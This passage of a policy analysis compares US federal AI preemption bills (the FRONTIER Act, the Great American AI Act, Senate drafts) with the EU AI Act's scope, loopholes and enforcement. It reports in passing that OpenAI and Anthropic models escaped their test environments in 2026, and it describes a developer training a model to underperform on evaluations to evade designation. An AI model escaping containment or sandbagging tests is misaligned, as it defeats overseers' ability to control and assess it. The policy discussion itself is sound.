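Under a single national rule, a developer would gain nothing by choosing Texas over California. It gains little even now, since the state laws mostly apply according to where a firm does business. Preemption would have more effect on where people lobby. Companies that lose in California can now turn to the federal government. Preemption would stop safety groups that lose at the federal level from turning to states such as New York or Illinois, as they can now.

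### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling forbids them to add anything. Suppose one state requires developers to publish a safety plan and pass a yearly audit, a second requires only the plan, and the other 48 require nothing. Congress then requires the plan everywhere. If the federal law is a floor, the first state can keep its audit requirement. A ceiling would end that requirement, leaving a developer that sells nationwide with fewer duties than before, since it already had to publish a plan.

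A federal ceiling can also be strict. If Congress required both the plan and the audit and barred states from adding to them, nobody would lose any existing protection. The loss to safety would be whatever the states would have added later, which is hard to estimate but probably not zero. Illinois added an audit within a year of SB 53 taking effect, and California began reconsidering its own law within two months of the Hugging Face break-in, both faster than Congress usually acts.

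A ceiling would also end the California effect, since a large state could no longer raise the national standard. This is the main attraction for critics of one state setting rules for everyone. Congress can soften a ceiling by limiting it to certain subjects, giving it an end date or letting state officials enforce the federal rule.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025, in the first serious attempt at preemption, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The moratorium included no federal safety rule to replace the state laws. Its supporters later offered to cut it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

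President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept such laws. The order imposed no safety duty or penalty on any developer, and it could not cancel a state law, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

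The order also called for a legislative proposal, and the White House published a framework in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and their control over zoning and their own use of AI, but they could no longer regulate AI development, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". That interstate nature is a reason for Congress to act, but it does not show that states have overstepped their powers in the meantime, since the Supreme Court let California regulate the pork sold there even though pig farming is also interstate.

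### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It was one of the first bipartisan plans to combine safety duties with preemption of state laws. The draft covers developers that have more than $50 million in revenue and have trained a model with over 10^26 operations. It reserves the heavier duties for those with revenue above $500 million.

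Most of these duties resemble California's. The main addition is independent verification organisations, which are private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A large developer would have to hire one within a year of the law's enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would check whether the company follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. Illinois's audit mostly checks whether the company follows its framework. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* gives a maximum fine of $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction.

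In return, for three years states could not pass or enforce any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. The ban would not cover laws on the use or deployment of AI, general laws, or ordinary lawsuits for damages. The Future of Privacy Forum expects problems where development and use overlap. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably stand, but one that requires a company to change how it trains or tests the model might not.

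Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the three states' frontier laws as "federalized" and listed a Californian law on disclosing training data among those the bill would preempt. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the present floor into "a federal ceiling". That is accurate for the first three years. The preemption clause would then expire and the remaining federal duties would become a floor, but several generations of models would come out before then.

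The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Some in the industry had the opposite complaint, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes one objection to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

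### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan took comments for seven weeks and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The bill therefore applies regardless of a developer's home state and covers foreign developers with American customers.

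The bill sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The figures for a very large developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. The spending test covers a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which California's revenue threshold of $500 million a year would not. But a company that has $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $900 million on AI in three years has the heavier duties in California and would not have them under the bill.

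The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the framework, whereas SB 53 leaves most of the content to the company. Very large developers would also need a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether their precautions are adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest assessors could easily disagree about whether precautions meet this standard, because the risk is a small and poorly known chance of a great many deaths.

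The bill's strongest provision is that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the procedure described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order lapses after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the government must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

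Violating such an order could bring a fine of $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the fine would be significant for a company of that size, but it could pay for months. The threat of prosecution is probably the better deterrent. The maximum fine for breaching the ordinary duties is $1 million per violation per day.

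No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This might prevent improvised measures like the June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models, although an official could still restrict a model for a different stated reason.

The preemption clause covers only the subjects that the bill itself regulates. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. The summary names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts as targets, so the word "new" does not appear to exempt laws already in force. Of the measures California is now considering, a requirement that developers be able to switch their models off might survive, because it is not obviously about transparency, audits or reporting. The proposal to place auditors inside the companies would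 be preempted.

The bill is stricter than the state laws of 2026 in several ways. It counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the July escape that SB 53 missed. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, cited a breakout from a developer's test environment that same week as the sort of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

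The proposal's weakness is that it could become outdated. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, those models will fall outside the law, and states that try to regulate the same subjects for them will face a dispute over preemption. There could also be a gap in regulation at first, because the framework and audit duties would begin no sooner than a year after enactment. Reactions collected by Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional press releases, are favorable to the narrower preemption but include a request that state laws stand until the federal replacements are ready.

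### The Senate drafts, Anthropic's bill and the November outline

In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill with a broader duty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the talks among John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, who would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. Because this duty would apply to the product as well as the paperwork, a company could breach it while fully following its own safety plan.

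The draft Senate bill would override state AI laws. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published the bill's text or any penalties, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the bill to face difficulties but considered it the most likely way for Congress to act that year. Democrats Brian Schatz and Mark Warner are backing another Senate bill.

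Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence under the bill. The government could block a model only after convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government can act first and the company can appeal afterwards, which matters if a model is dangerous for days rather than months. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. After safety advocates complained, the company said this wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

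The newest House plan, by contrast, would set minimum federal rules and let states go further. On November 19, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks from frontier developers, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and Maloy wants to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

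| Measure | Who it covers | Strongest power | Highest penalty | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | States, not developers | Federal lawsuits against state laws | Loss of some broadband money | Stand unless a court strikes them down |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue; heavier duties above $500 million | Licensed auditors every six months; injunctions | $1 million per violation per day | None on model development for three years |
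| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model | $10 million per violation per day; prosecution if wilful | None on frontier transparency, audits or incident reports |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Government can block a release | No figure published | Overridden |
| SAFE AI Act, outline of November 2026 | Frontier developers | Emergency power to stop a model | Civil penalties | May go further |

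None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the FRONTIER Act since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees, and the SAFE AI Act has no final text yet. Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Pending bills will lapse when this Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and President Trump can veto whatever passes.

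The change of majority does not settle whether a federal rule would be a floor or a ceiling, because both parties are divided on the question. Three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would set a ceiling, and one of the three people who wrote the plan for a floor is a Republican. State laws apply in the meantime.

### What differing state laws cost

Supporters of a ceiling argue that complying with many state laws is expensive. Obernolte's and Trahan's colleagues warn of a patchwork of fifty states. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), the libertarian Cato Institute's assessment of Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, presents a federal law as a way to reduce the burden on companies. None of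 them gives a figure, and nobody appears to have measured what a frontier developer spends to comply with the laws of California, New York and Illinois together, or how much of that a single federal law would save.

The saving from a single federal rule depends on how much the state laws differ. Suppose that writing and running a safety framework costs $10 million a year. If ten states share a template and each state after the first adds $500,000 in filings and legal advice, a developer pays $14.5 million a year. If each state requires its own framework, the developer pays $100 million. The three existing laws are much closer to the first case, since a developer can meet the shortest reporting deadline everywhere and needs only one audit, for Illinois. CSIS also notes that the most demanding state bills failed and that those that passed mirror what the industry already does, which keeps the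 extra cost low.

The complaint is stronger for other AI laws, on chatbots, hiring or the labelling of AI-made images, because states have taken different approaches and some of the affected firms are small. Yet the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws in place and remove the state laws that are most alike, which apply to the firms that can best afford lawyers.

Evidence from banking suggests that a single federal rulebook can still be expensive to follow. Research on the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, found that it raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and some stopped offering certain mortgages.

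### The race with China

Another argument, which applies to safety rules at every level of government, is that the United States is in a race with China, that rules slow American developers down, and that the country should therefore postpone them until its lead is secure. Cruz made this argument in 2025, saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice" and tests its assumptions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a long reply that is also the source of the banking figures above.

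OpenAI combined the argument about the race with the fear that companies would move. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it warned of "regulatory arbitrage", which Abiri takes to mean that development would move to places with minimal oversight. It also said that state rules could weaken the country's competitiveness and security, and that a patchwork "risks bogging down innovation". It asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. In August 2026, however, it was asking California for a stricter law.

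Other evidence Abiri collects suggests that safety rules are a minor reason for firms to move. Anthropic told the White House in 2025 that a shortage of electricity might force American developers to relocate overseas. In a British survey, 43% of technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Britain had no general AI law at the time, and the evidence given to Parliament with the survey pointed to shortages of capital and skilled staff.

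The argument for dropping safety rules to win the AI race assumes that a lead will last. Abiri disputes this by citing Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking by users shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. If rivals catch up within months, a country that drops its safety rules accepts a risk that outlasts the advantage it gains.

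A supporter of the race can use the same figures to argue the opposite. When the lead is only a few months, a rule that delays development by a few months may let China take the lead, whereas a country five years ahead could afford to be careful. A short lead therefore makes delay riskier, but it also makes winning less valuable. Which effect is larger depends on what a country could do with those months, which Abiri's figures do not show.

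The argument also holds only if safety rules cause a substantial delay and China has none, but China does have them. Its rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators completed their assessment. Analysts in China warned that the rules might slow Chinese firms more than Western ones.

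This disproves the claim that Chinese developers face no rules, but it does not show that the burden is equal. The Chinese rules mostly concern political content, and they apply to public services rather than to training a model or using it internally. The government also removed a general licensing requirement from the draft to help the industry. China was willing to delay products for a purpose it cared about, but by March 2025 regulators had registered 346 services, and Abiri reports that most leading models got through the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

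The speed of a review depends partly on who pays for it. The median US review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge companies fees and set deadlines for its reviews. The Great American AI Act would take a similar approach by authorising $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and letting it charge developers and auditors. An underfunded office with the power to block models could cause the delay that opponents fear.

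Finally, Abiri replies that winning without safeguards may leave a country less secure. Rivals can steal or copy a model, and a system that helps amateurs make biological weapons endangers the country that built it as much as any other. The argument is persuasive for duties such as protecting model weights, which slow development a little and keep the work from Chinese rivals. It is weaker for a power to halt a model, because the country could lose its lead during a long halt while a Chinese laboratory continued the same research.

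Even if the race argument is right, it supports light rules or quick reviews and gives no particular reason for a federal ceiling on state rules, because a strict federal law would slow developers as much as a strict state law. A federal law would have one advantage against a foreign competitor, since Washington can restrict imports, payments and access to American cloud services, and California mostly cannot. Those restrictions would help little against a company that releases its model weights for free.

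## The European Union's AI Act: a rule that follows the sale

The European Union, like the US federal government but unlike California, can shut a foreign company out of a large market. Its AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, uses that power to regulate developers that have no office in Europe. The Act's duties depend mostly on where a developer sells its AI, so one in San Francisco or Shanghai has much the same duties as one in Paris. No frontier developer appears to have left the EU market because of the Act, though some have launched products there late.

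The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a finished application, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into other products.

### How the Act reaches a company abroad

Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is a company that develops the product, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A free chatbot therefore counts.

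The Act also covers companies abroad that sell no AI in the EU, if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt sends loan applications to a firm in Singapore, which scores them with its own AI program. The Act applies to the firm because the bank uses the scores in Germany, even though the firm has not sold the program to anyone. This provision covers only AI systems. A developer of a general-purpose model comes under the Act by putting the model on the EU market.

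*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that Article 2 applies if someone uses an AI system's output in the EU, whereas the recital, an introductory passage that explains the article, refers to output that the company intended for use there. The difference matters if, for example, a Canadian consultant uses an AI tool to write a report for a client in Toronto, and the client forwards it to its Madrid office. The consultant seems to fall under the article's wording but not the recital's. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so the consultant faces some legal risk, although a regulator would have little reason to pursue the case.

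A company based outside the EU that provides general-purpose AI models must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling there. The representative keeps the technical documents, answers the regulator's questions and must resign if it believes the provider is breaking the Act. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The representative gives regulators a contact inside the EU but no access to the provider's money. If a provider has no European assets and refuses to pay a fine, the main sanction left is to restrict its sales.

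Because the Act focuses on supply to the market, it excludes research, testing and development before a product's release, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also excludes AI for purely military, defence or national security purposes.

### Duties on general-purpose models

Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and give companies that build on the models the information they need. Providers must also have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties but not the other two. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

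The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the EU as a whole. It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model below it because of its capabilities.

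The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Unlike California, the EU sets no minimum revenue for these duties, so they apply even to a start-up with €20 million in sales if its model is above the threshold.

### The code of practice and the companies that refused it

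The Act describes these duties in general terms. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the code to show how it complies with the Act.

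By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code of practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

Meta's duties under the Act stayed the same after it refused the code, but it had to find its own way to prove compliance. The Commission had warned that companies outside the code could expect more questions. Signing brings only a modest advantage. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a legal act.

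Under this arrangement, refusing to sign does little harm to safety if the regulator checks the companies that refuse. Otherwise, refusing could be an easy way to do less. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the regulator now expects each provider either to have signed or to comply with the three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents foreign providers in the EU, so he has seen the requests himself, but he has a commercial interest in companies taking them seriously.

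### OpenAI's remark about leaving

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He worried that the draft might classify ChatGPT and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as high-risk. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. In September the company announced an office in Dublin, and two years later it signed the code.

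The final Act does not treat a general-purpose model as high-risk merely because someone could use it for a high-risk purpose. That is close to what OpenAI wanted, but Altman's remark probably made little difference. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy also pressed for lighter rules on these models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. Those companies had influence without needing to threaten to leave, because their governments wanted them to succeed at home.

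OpenAI's threat was also weak because the Act applies to AI sold in the EU, wherever the seller is based. To escape it, the company would have had to give up its European customers to rivals.

### Ways around the Act

A company may still be able to avoid some duties without breaking the law or leaving the market. *Red Teaming AI Policy* sorts the methods by how much of the Act they avoid. A company can try to stay outside the Act's scope, qualify for an exemption, or accept that the Act applies but choose a category with lighter duties. The paper cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems or models and add as much as 17% to development costs, which gives companies a motive to avoid these duties.

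A company can try to stay outside the Act's scope by putting a person between the AI and the European customer. Suppose a recruitment company outside the EU uses an AI program to score applicants for a job in Munich. If it sent the employer the scores, the Act would cover it. Instead, its staff read the scores, write a shortlist and send only that. The company can then argue that the employer is using a human decision, not the output of an AI system. The applicants may be no better protected, because people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice. The recital about intended use exists partly to prevent this kind of circumvention, but no court has yet decided whether it does.

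The exemption for scientific research could help a company that later turns its research into a product. Suppose it collects medical images and trains a model on them for research only, so the Act does not apply. A year later, another team in the company uses the same images to train a diagnostic program for sale to hospitals. The Act covers this program, but by then the company may not be able to tell where all the images came from. *Red Teaming AI Policy* compares this to Japan's use of a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

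A developer could use the compute threshold to get into a lighter category. Suppose it trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and keeps that model for internal use. The developer then distils it into a smaller model, using 6 × 10^24 operations, and sells only the smaller one in the EU. The smaller model is below the threshold, although it may have much of the larger model's ability. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk, but the developer might respond by choosing tests on which the model does badly or by training it to underperform.

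These strategies are mostly hypotheses, supported by examples from other areas of law, because companies had only begun to adapt to the Act when the paper appeared in 2025. They are probably least useful to frontier developers, which want to sell their best models directly to millions of Europeans. Putting staff between the model and the customer is impractical at that scale, and selling only a smaller model would lose them business. A company that sells loan scores or shortlists can rearrange its work much more cheaply.

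Frontier developers may have a reason to train models outside the EU. The Act requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training done elsewhere. A developer that trains in Texas may therefore be able to use material it could not use in Ireland, and then sell the model in both places.

### What the July 2026 amendments delayed

The Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk AI systems, which include some systems used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. Companies that build these systems must manage the risks, document the systems and assess whether they comply with the Act before selling them. Companies that use the systems have lighter duties. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them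 a few days before that date.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market; otherwise unchanged |
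| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date could raise costs significantly. They did not mention companies moving abroad in their explanation. The problem was real, since a company can hardly design a product to meet a standard that does not exist yet. Still, people who apply for jobs or loans will wait 16 months longer for the protection.

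The amendments also reduced some duties permanently. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a narrower definition of safety components and simpler paperwork for companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover. AI in machinery will come mainly under the EU's machinery law instead. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a particular level of it.

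The new deadline lets companies avoid the requirements by selling early. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company with a hiring program therefore has a reason to launch it in November 2027 and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make it safer. Companies gain less from doing this with systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 in any case.

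### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Until December 2027, the Act will regulate the makers of general-purpose models, but most duties on high-risk systems will not yet apply. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) offers a way to think about this split. It uses game theory to study a general-purpose developer, here called the maker, and a specialist that adapts the maker's model for a particular use such as medicine.

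The game begins when a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the maker, the specialist or both. The two companies then agree on how to share the revenue. The maker invests in safety first, bringing the technology to a level *s*₀, and the specialist can then raise it to a final level *s*₁. Either company can walk away, leaving both with nothing. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

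In the simplest version, with the costs and the price of safety set to 1 and revenue split equally, the profits are

maker: *s*₁/2 − *s*₀²

specialist: *s*₁/2 − (*s*₁ − *s*₀)².

With no rule, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.4, a level the product already exceeds, the maker can spend nothing on safety and leave the specialist to do all the work. The specialist still makes a small profit by complying, so it does not drop out. The final product is then less safe than it was without the rule.

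The table shows this case and two others, calculated from the same formulas.

| Rule | Maker's safety level | Final safety level | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Maker must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Maker must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

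Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire. A rule that requires at least the safety level the companies would have reached without it cannot backfire in this way.

Their other main result is more encouraging. The right minimum levels for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer, as in the last row. Both would gain if each invested more, but the specialist moves last, so without a rule it would do better by breaking a promise to invest more. The rule makes that promise credible, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

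The model suggests that the EU delayed the part of the Act that was safer to delay. It postponed the duties on high-risk systems but kept those on general-purpose models, and a rule on makers alone, as in the third row, still improves safety, although less than rules on both. Doing the reverse would have risked the case in which regulation backfires. The model also gives a reason not to make the delay permanent, because the best result in the table needs duties on both.

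However, the game matches the Act only loosely. It measures safety with a single number, so a specialist can make up for whatever the maker neglects. In practice, a hospital software company can test for errors in diagnosis but can do little about an AI model's ability to help with a cyberattack. The Act's duties on makers mostly concern large-scale dangers of that kind, while its high-risk rules cover problems such as bias and poor reliability. Many duties also require documents or procedures, and a company can meet them without making its product safer.

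The game also assumes that the regulator enforces every rule perfectly and that customers always pay for more safety. Some makers sell finished products themselves, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and cannot leave the work to a separate specialist. Most importantly, the companies in the game have nowhere else to sell. A real developer that stays out of the EU keeps its revenue from the rest of the world, so a strict rule may drive it away even where the model predicts it would comply. The EU can therefore use the results as a warning about which companies to regulate, but not to decide how strict to be.

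### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing to answer a request for information. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue would be about $138 million for 2025 and $489 million for the first half of 2026 alone, compared with SB 53's $1 million per violation.

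The July amendments also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a model made by the system's provider or another company in the same group. This limits jurisdiction shopping inside the EU. A developer cannot get a more lenient regulator for its chatbot by putting its European office in a different member state, or by having one subsidiary make the model and another the chatbot. National authorities still supervise some of these systems, mainly in sectors that already have their own supervisors.

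The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24. According to Mätzler, the requests went to providers of general-purpose models, and providers whose models have systemic risk received extra questions about their heavier duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it find problems that companies have not reported.

The harder test came this summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped from their test environments, including in the Hugging Face break-in. ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that the Commission was discussing the escapes with both companies by August 1. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal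 requests about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

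The Act may not cover these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers doubt it does, because the models were still in testing and the Act excludes testing before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Another possible argument is that the exclusion does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, but this is an awkward fit because the companies had meant to keep these tests away from the real world.

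If the Commission's view is rejected, a developer could run its most dangerous experiments before release without breaking the Act, even if those experiments damaged computers in Europe. The Act will apply to work inside an American laboratory on a model that nobody in Europe has bought if the view is accepted. The Commission's authority over the developer would still come from the other models it sells in the EU, so the Commission would have no authority over a laboratory that sold nothing there.

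The AI Office must also be able to check what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to enforce the Act fully, if necessary by removing models from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify figures such as the computation used in training. Otherwise, a developer could avoid those duties by reporting a number below 10^25.

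## Models delayed or withheld in Europe and Britain

Some developers that stay in the EU market release products in Europe weeks or months after launching them in the United States, or not at all. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, found in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) that companies had delayed or withheld about one model release in nine in the EU and one in fourteen in Britain, mostly because of data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release by May 2026.

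### Counting 375 releases

The researchers collected 375 releases of large language models (the AI behind chatbots) by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared the EU and Britain with the United States, so the share delayed or withheld covers only models that Americans had first. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

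| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Approximate number out of 375 | 41 | 26 |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days, web app only | None |

The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases in total. This is close to the sum of 41 and 26, so they evidently counted a model twice if it came late to both places, and the number of different models affected is probably well below 68.

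They attributed 56 of the 68 cases (82%) mainly to regulation and nine (13%) mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or a product that was not ready. That leaves three cases without a main cause. Companies had 750 opportunities to launch on time (375 releases in two markets), and regulation was the main obstacle in 56 of them, or 7.5%.

The researchers call these attributions tentative, and regulation was not necessarily the only cause in the 56 cases. Public information about a delay often comes from the company's own explanation, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator rather than admit that its product is unfinished. Still, at least 23 of the 56 attributions would have to be wrong for regulation to account for less than half of all cases. That many errors are unlikely if they are isolated mistakes, but possible if companies routinely exaggerate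 the role of regulation.

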